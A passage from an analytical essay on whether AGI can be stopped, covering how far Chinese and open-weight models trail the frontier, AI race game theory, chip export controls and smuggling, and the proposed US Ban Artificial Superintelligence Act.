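| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so the exact order could be wrong. The entries for xAI and DeepSeek are older than the rest, and both companies have since released newer models. In September, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi announced a model that it ranked above the best from Moonshot and Z.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). So in late 2026 about ten companies could train a model at or near the frontier, roughly half of them American and half Chinese. A stricter count would include only three or four, all American.

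Money explains much of this. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The leading developers will soon have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each.

Many more companies can reach a level of ability that the leaders have already passed. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a quarter of the estimate for GPT-4, yet the model scores 148. Even if the leaders stopped advancing, the number of companies within reach of AGI would probably keep growing, because AGI is a fixed level of ability, though people disagree about where it lies.

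### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models, many of which come from Chinese companies, with the best closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of around three months. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But the private tests may exaggerate it, because some outside companies that host open models run them badly.

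The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the cyberattack skills of two Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than another closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. The institute puts the overall lag of open-weight models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

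The gap may not be shrinking steadily. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, lagged by 6 to 7 months on that index.

Single releases can also mislead. In May, Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts this estimate with Moonshot's release, ten weeks later, of Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks do not measure the capabilities Amodei was talking about. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was far behind the leading American ones when the British and American government institutes tested it on offensive cyber tasks.

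### Whether the followers could lead

A company with less computing power can keep up with the leaders by inventing better methods, copying theirs or distilling their models. Epoch AI doubts that poorer companies invent faster than rich ones, because testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power and rich companies pay researchers more.

Other groups can copy an AI advance quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

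Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, helps more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But very small distilled models lose much of the original's ability. R1 scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the computing a company needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

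If the leading companies stopped, followers could probably match today's best models within months by copying and distillation. To go further, they would have to make the discoveries themselves, with a fraction of the leaders' computing power. If their training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the recent rate for notable models, they would need about 1.6 years to close a tenfold gap. It could take longer if chips were scarce, or less time after a major discovery.

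Amodei is probably right that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, as long as another leading company kept going. If all the leaders stopped together, the delay would probably be much longer than the measured lag of a few months, but it would still be only a delay unless something stopped the followers as well.

### The size of the prize

The leading companies reportedly have large revenues, but the figures are uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and a report in August put the figure at just over $40 billion. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's at more than $65 billion. These figures are run rates, which project recent sales over a whole year, not revenue either company has earned in any twelve months.

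Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of this spending is for AI.

The companies hope to earn much more than their present revenue. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) says that a company could capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion yearly economic output by replacing human labour. Even 1% would be $1 trillion a year.

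States also have a military motive to build AGI. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) say the case for racing rests on the belief that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that such an advantage would require a sudden leap in military power and a way to defeat other states' nuclear deterrents. AGI might not provide either, and its benefits might go mainly to whichever state spread it best through its economy, which would make being first less valuable.

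### Whether a large prize defeats all restraint

People who think AGI is inevitable reason that with so much to gain, somebody will always be willing to pay the cost and break the rules. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly said that if the United States alone halted AI development, China would gain an enormous advantage. It pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in working towards superintelligence.

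But a large reward does not guarantee that anyone will pursue it promptly. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think. Penicillin did arrive, however, so the example is evidence only of delay. Companies are also already pursuing AGI energetically.

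The reward also depends on law. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and would earn $1 trillion if its owners could sell the result. Investors would expect to lose money if they thought the chance of a government allowing the sale was below 10%. Governments have already interrupted sales. In 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and US officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reports. A credible ban could therefore cut off most private funding before anyone broke it. It would have less effect on a government that wanted AGI for its army, because that government would not need customers.

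Builders might also lose by succeeding. Aguirre argues that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it, so a company or state that built it to become powerful would be disappointed. If he is right and builders come to believe him, they will expect a loss, and the size of that loss will be a reason not to build AGI. Most builders, however, see some risk of disaster and some chance of an enormous gain. Whether they should build it then depends on how likely and how large each outcome is, and on their rivals.

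### When racing pays

Grace analyses this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and building costs 1 unit. If only one builds, the builder takes 10 units from the other. If anyone builds, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10, on top of any building costs. A player who builds alone can therefore expect

(1 − p) × 9 + p × (−11) = 9 − 20p

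If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10p. A player who refrains while the other builds loses 10 in either case. The table gives player A's expected payoff first, then player B's.

| What the players do | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A builds | 7, −10 | −1, −10 | −10, −10 |
| Both build | −2, −2 | −6, −6 | −10.5, −10.5 |

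At 10%, A does better by building whether or not B builds. Building gets A 7 rather than 0 if B doesn't build, and −2 rather than −10 if B does. The same is true of B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and get −2, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built.

At 50%, A should build if B builds but refrain if B refrains, because building alone now has an expected payoff of −1. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, since neither player gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a rabbit alone but must work together to catch a stag. At 95%, refraining is better whatever the other player does.

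With Grace's numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt at 45%, and building stops being worthwhile in any case at 90%. She made the numbers up, so these thresholds are only illustrations. The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) gives a more general rule. If winning is worth W and a catastrophe costs D, both compared with nobody building, mutual restraint becomes stable when p exceeds

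W / (W + D)

In Grace's game W is 9 and D is 11, which gives a threshold of 45%. The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival.

It does affect how much the players must trust each other. Suppose p is 50% in Grace's game and A thinks that B will refrain with probability q. A's expected payoff is −10(1 − q) from refraining and −q − 6(1 − q) from building, so refraining is better only if q is above 80%. If losing to a rival were twice as bad, q would have to be above 90%. If p rose to 70% instead, q would only have to be above 29%. Trust becomes harder with more players, because to be 80% sure that nine independent rivals will all refrain, a player must be about 98% sure of each one. An agreement is therefore possible in a stag hunt, but it will probably fail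 unless the parties can check on each other.

One reader of the blog post objected that the benefit of winning could equal or exceed the harm of a catastrophe. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see it as the difference between dying and living almost forever, and so might accept a risk that would be terrible for the country.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds differences in strength between the two states and assumes that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. By the simpler rule above, mutual restraint would then be stable only if a catastrophe were at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. In the paper's model, states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, because a small extra effort could decide the outcome. A state far ahead may prefer to pause, but the other may then race to overtake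 it. If this is right, the short lag between American and Chinese AI models makes restraint harder. The paper is a preprint, and one of its authors, Aguirre, belongs to an institute that has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman point to a risk that Grace's game omits. If a state expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence, it has a reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project succeeds. The belief that motivates the race therefore also makes it dangerous, even for a state that could keep its AI under control. This is a strong argument against a deliberate race for military dominance, but a weaker one against gradual commercial progress, in which no rival sees a moment that would justify an attack.

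Nearly all of this analysis is about superintelligence. If governments expect AGI to be much easier to control, they will give it a lower p, and the game will be closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint on AGI is easier to sustain if governments believe it would quickly lead to superintelligence.

### How companies and governments see their incentives

The fact that people are racing to build AI does not prove that racing is in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities that each hurry to drag in a wooden horse before their enemies do, without knowing whether it contains treasure or soldiers. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that racing is rational. It offers less reassurance that AGI won't be built, because people who misjudge their interests can still build it.

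In 2026 many people in the industry said publicly that they wanted a way out of the race. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

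Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that AI may soon need to slow down but that no company can risk slowing down alone. The letter fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally well, since players in both games prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. It counts against the idea that the reward is so attractive that those pursuing it would reject any limit. But the signatories want to control the pace of development, and few of them have said they would give up AGI altogether.

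The Chinese government has publicly rejected calls to slow AI development. Asked about these calls in September 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. RBC-Ukraine's *Китай слідом за Трампом не підтримує сповільнення розвитку ШІ* reports that the ministry also called AI development an unstoppable trend. In December, Chinese AI experts rejected a slowdown and argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures, according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

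This is evidence that China will not slow down at the request of American companies. It is weaker evidence about what China would do if the United States offered to accept equal limits. Some of the Americans who called for a slowdown also wanted tighter restrictions on Chinese developers, and the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back. A government could prefer mutual restraint and still refuse a proposal it expected would leave it permanently behind. China's cyberspace regulator has also warned that officials need to monitor whether AI could outgrow people's ability to control it.

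Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived risk is rising, citing open letters by researchers and polls of the American public. But in September President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that fears of AI taking over were a "hoax" and that the United States must beat China. A leader who believes the risk is near zero will think the race is worth winning, whatever the true risk is.

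## Control of the chip supply

A government that wants AGI for its army needs chips to train it on, and so does a company that thinks AGI is worth the risk. A handful of companies make nearly all the suitable chips. If they refused to supply a buyer, or stopped production altogether, wanting to build AGI would not be enough. This dependence is the most concrete reason to think that governments could stop AGI, and the United States and its allies have already used it in a limited way against China by restricting its access to advanced chips.

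### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia and most other chip designers own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry prints the circuits in layers onto a silicon disc called a wafer by shining patterned light on it. This step is called lithography, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

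Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is very hard to produce. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes machines that fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which creates plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius. The machines focus the light with mirrors that take months to make. The most advanced machines weigh 180 tons, and one typically costs around $250 million. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it makes about 70 a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*.

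The processor also needs memory that delivers data fast enough to keep it busy. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips. In the last step, packaging, a manufacturer mounts the processor and several of these stacks side by side on a base with thousands of tiny wires. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) names the companies that dominate each step.

| Step | Main companies | Share |
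|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia has about half of all units and over 66% of computing capacity |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all leading AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Most of the supply between them |
| Packaging | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips |

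Samsung and Intel also make chips with ASML's machines, so TSMC's position depends on more than its equipment. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025, measured by value. With so few major buyers, a large order from anyone else would be easy to notice.

### Finding and excluding large projects

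Frontier projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and each chip draws around 1,000 watts. A project with 100,000 chips needs about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. The developer has to buy the chips from a few sellers who know their customers, and house them in buildings whose power supplies outsiders can see. Analysts can also compare rival sites. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

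Governments can exclude a developer by denying it chips, or exclude a whole country by denying it the machines that make them. Restricting the machines should be more dependable, because a server is much easier to smuggle than a 180-ton machine that needs specialists to run it. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine to a customer in China.

### Export controls since 2022

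The US government began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block sales of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips, and it tightened the rules in 2023. It added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the turn of 2025. In April 2025 it extended the rules to the H20, an Nvidia chip sold specifically to the Chinese market, but partly loosened them later that year.

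Its policy on a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, changed even more abruptly. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Until then, officials had refused such exports by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* explains that a rule of January 2026 replaced this default with case-by-case review. Sales to China could not exceed half of shipments to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and chips that passed through the country faced a 25% tariff.

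The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, but the Chinese government then restricted imports because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

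On 16 November the US government moved to limit sales to foreign data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. The next day Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 or related chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter, and it did not explain why it had stopped.

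### What China obtained anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

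Trade records also suggest this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Still, the controls seem to have kept China far behind in total computing power. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips it makes itself. American companies also spend far more, so nobody knows exactly what the shares would have been without the controls.

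The smuggled chips matter more if the aim is to prevent AGI. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 660,000 of them could supply about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. About 1% of them could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in that time. A control that lets this many chips through can keep a country behind its rivals without keeping its AI below any particular level of ability.

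### Chips made in China

Huawei is the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best chip performs about half as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's expected output in 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

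Much of this output depends on foreign parts. Huawei bought roughly $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company in 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled some 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls on memory took effect. Of the chips Huawei will make in 2026, only about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM, and half will use a slower type of memory. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year, and calculates that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

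The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached a similar result using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production. It estimated that Huawei's output would equal 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's production rises every year, but Nvidia's grows faster, so the percentage falls.

SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, has no EUV machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which split each fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another. According to the lithography expert Chris Mack, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure, so EUV is cheaper when a pattern needs more than three. Each extra exposure also has to line up with the earlier ones, which creates more chances for defects.

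SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its newest chips. SMIC is also slower. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip, Huawei's main AI product, takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, while TSMC needs about three months for similar chips. But SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

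These figures are usually quoted to show that China is losing a race, and the ratio to Nvidia is the right measure of that. But whether the controls could prevent AGI depends on how much computing power China has, regardless of how much its rivals have. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, but more than half of its output in 2026, when many people in the industry think AGI is close.

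However, a chip's rated computing power does not guarantee that it can complete a training run. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software may improve as more Chinese developers use it, and the controls give them a strong reason to.

### China's own lithography machines

China's progress beyond this depends largely on whether it can make EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by taking apart and copying ASML's technology. The machine generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by the time of the report. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

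The hardest part to copy is the optical system, which ASML buys from the German company Carl Zeiss. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 but did not get to commercial chips until 2019. At the same pace, China would get there in about 2043. China will probably be faster, because its engineers know that the approach works and some of them have done it before. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and only the timing was uncertain. But Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald that a machine fit for mass production is unlikely within a decade.

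News since then is consistent with slow progress. In autumn 2026 a Chinese start-up exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts, but did not switch it on. Some of ASML's early machines had sources of 125 to 150 watts, which was still far too little for mass production, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. In October the Huawei executive Richard Yu acknowledged that China still relies on DUV, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026).

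Chinese companies are also working on ways to manage without EUV. One has started making its own advanced DUV machines, with about 5 planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reports. These machines are far less capable than ASML's, but they would give SMIC an alternative if Western governments also cut off DUV machines and repairs. Huawei plans to stack two layers of circuits, which packs in more transistors without shrinking them. Its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030. Export controls do not cover most of the bonding tools needed for stacking.

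The controls have therefore delayed Chinese chipmaking by years. Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's and expects the gap to last until at least 2030. There is no sign that the controls have stopped Chinese chipmaking permanently, or that they could. But they were a weak test of whether restricting chips can prevent AGI, since the US government aimed to keep China behind while American companies bought as many chips as they could. Smugglers could divert chips from this huge legal market. If TSMC stopped making AI chips altogether, smugglers could only move chips that already existed.

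### If production stopped

If every factory stopped making AI chips, developers would keep using the existing chips until they failed. Epoch AI found that a leading chip typically drops out of frontier training about 3.9 years after its release, but that is because developers replace it with a better one.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its open-weight models, reports how often such chips fail. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times and faulty HBM another 72 times. If each of these 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the loss would have been 1.3% in 54 days, or about 9% a year. The actual rate is probably lower for healthy chips, since operators can often restart or repair a faulty one, but it may be higher for old chips or if nobody makes spare parts.

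If 9% of the remaining chips fail each year, 62% will still work after five years and 39% after ten. Of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025, about 12 million would still work after five years and 8 million after ten.

The size of the training runs that remain possible depends mainly on newer chips, which are much more powerful. Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is about 23 million H100-equivalents. The table shows how much computation a developer could do in 100 days with 1% of the chips surviving from that output at three failure rates, again assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for each H100-equivalent.

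| Chips lost each year | Still working after 5 years | After 10 years | 100-day run on 1% of survivors after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Even in the worst case, a developer with 1% of the surviving chips could still do a training run roughly four times as large as GPT-4's after ten years. A government that gathered all the surviving chips could do a run a hundred times as large as the developer's. At the 9% rate, the government's run would reach 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days if it could connect nearly 9 million H100-equivalents, but nobody has ever connected that many.

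Better methods would also offset the losses. If 9% of the chips fail each year, training methods need to become only about 10% more efficient each year to compensate. Progress under a cap on computing would probably be slow, but still faster than that. If methods became 30% more efficient each year, the surviving chips could achieve about five times as much after ten years as the whole stock could at the start.

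A halt would still prevent a large increase in computing power. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and five more years of such growth would multiply it nearly a hundredfold. If AGI needs much more computing power than anyone can assemble now, a halt could postpone it for decades. If today's stock is already enough, governments would also have to find and control existing chips, which would require something like inspections under a treaty.

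### Who controls the controls

Any such barrier lasts only as long as governments choose to maintain it, and the US government's record on Nvidia's H200 chip is not encouraging. Within months, it went from presumptively refusing sales to China to approving them, after lobbying by Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Kessler has publicly defended the policy, arguing that controls should change as technology does.

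A halt in advanced chip production would be easier to maintain because no single government controls everything needed to make the chips. If the United States wanted to resume production after a general halt, it would still need Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and, for most of its memory, South Korean suppliers. A refusal by any one of them would seriously disrupt production, but might not stop it at once. TSMC, for example, already has EUV machines and could keep using them for as long as it could maintain them without ASML.

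More fundamentally, the governments most able to impose a halt are close to the companies best placed to build AGI. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power and uses its influence over the chip supply chain to stay ahead. Chip controls can keep AGI from countries outside that chain, but they cannot make the countries inside it willing to stop developing it.

Export controls also give the excluded state a reason to build its own industry. Reuters traces the Shenzhen prototype to a six-year government drive, which would have begun around 2019. By then the United States had started pressing the Netherlands over EUV, and it blacklisted Huawei at about that time, but the broad controls of 2022 were still years away. China might have wanted its own industry anyway. Its reluctance to accept H200s that the US government was willing to let it buy suggests that lifting the controls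 now would not end the effort.

Defenders of chip controls can reply that a second supply chain takes many years to build and that other countries would see it coming. China's experience supports the first claim well. Despite enormous sums of money, thousands of engineers and former ASML staff, it still can't make a chip with its own EUV machine. The second claim is only partly true. Engineers in Shenzhen worked under false names, and the public learned of the prototype months after it was running. Mass production would be much harder to hide because it needs large factories and a steady supply of materials. Analysts already estimate Huawei's output by taking its chips apart and tracing its suppliers.

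So other countries would probably have a few years' warning, which they could use to tighten the controls while China still needs foreign parts. The prototype contains restricted components from Nikon and Canon, and its builders salvage other parts from old ASML machines, which they can buy second-hand. Once a complete Chinese supply chain existed, other countries would lose this leverage, and a halt would need China's agreement.

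Finally, someone could find a method that needs far less computing. If training an AGI took only 10²⁴ FLOP, about 290 H100-equivalents could do it in 100 days, and smugglers already move far more than that. Chip controls might delay the discovery of such a method, but once someone published it, a shortage of chips would no longer prevent AGI.

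## National laws and company pauses

A law could prohibit AGI no matter how few chips it takes to build, provided the government can find the people building it. The most ambitious attempt so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the US Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. Both versions went to committee.

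### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any not yet released, as The Standard reports. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. A president could therefore shorten the pause by hiring quickly, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Afterwards, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also need to submit plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*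 (2026).

The threshold is high enough that the pause would not have covered Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable than GPT-4. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year, and large enough cuts could offset improvements in training methods.

The permanent ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying superintelligence, or any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". This means a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of six such traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions.

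People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence already built.

### Whether the ban covers AGI

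Sanders and Casar, the bill's sponsors, narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or can easily be modified to do so. A ban using that definition would cover AGI, which by definition matches human performance. The bill they introduced three weeks later covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would not cover an AI system that merely matched people at everything.

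The change matters less in practice than it seems to. AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others, so one that had reached human level at its weakest tasks would probably be well above it at most of the rest. A system that matched people at nearly all cognitive tasks could also very probably automate AI research, since that is a cognitive task too. The ban on precursor traits would then apply, so the bill would in effect prohibit AGI, though that isn't its aim.

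The bill may prohibit much more than that. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill's own sponsors describe today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers, and the bill lists both traits. On this reading, it would outlaw frontier models that companies already sell. Developers would have to stop well short of AGI, which would leave a wide margin of safety. But Congress would also have to take away products that many people use, and that makes the bill harder to pass.

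### Its prospects after the midterms

The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari called for the party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda from its first day in control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*.

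The full bill is very unlikely to become law before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January 2027. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal with China, declined to endorse the ban and asked for a more measured approach.

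Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thinks some Republicans might support it. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But a law that banned only recursive self-improvement would leave human researchers free to build AGI themselves.

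If Congress passed a permanent ban, a later Congress could repeal it. If each new Congress, elected every two years, had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance of repeal would be 40% within twenty years and 72% within fifty. The real chance might be lower, because the 60-vote rule and the veto can block a repeal as well as a new law. However, a president who disliked the ban could weaken it by not prosecuting anyone.

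### Laws that regulate without prohibiting

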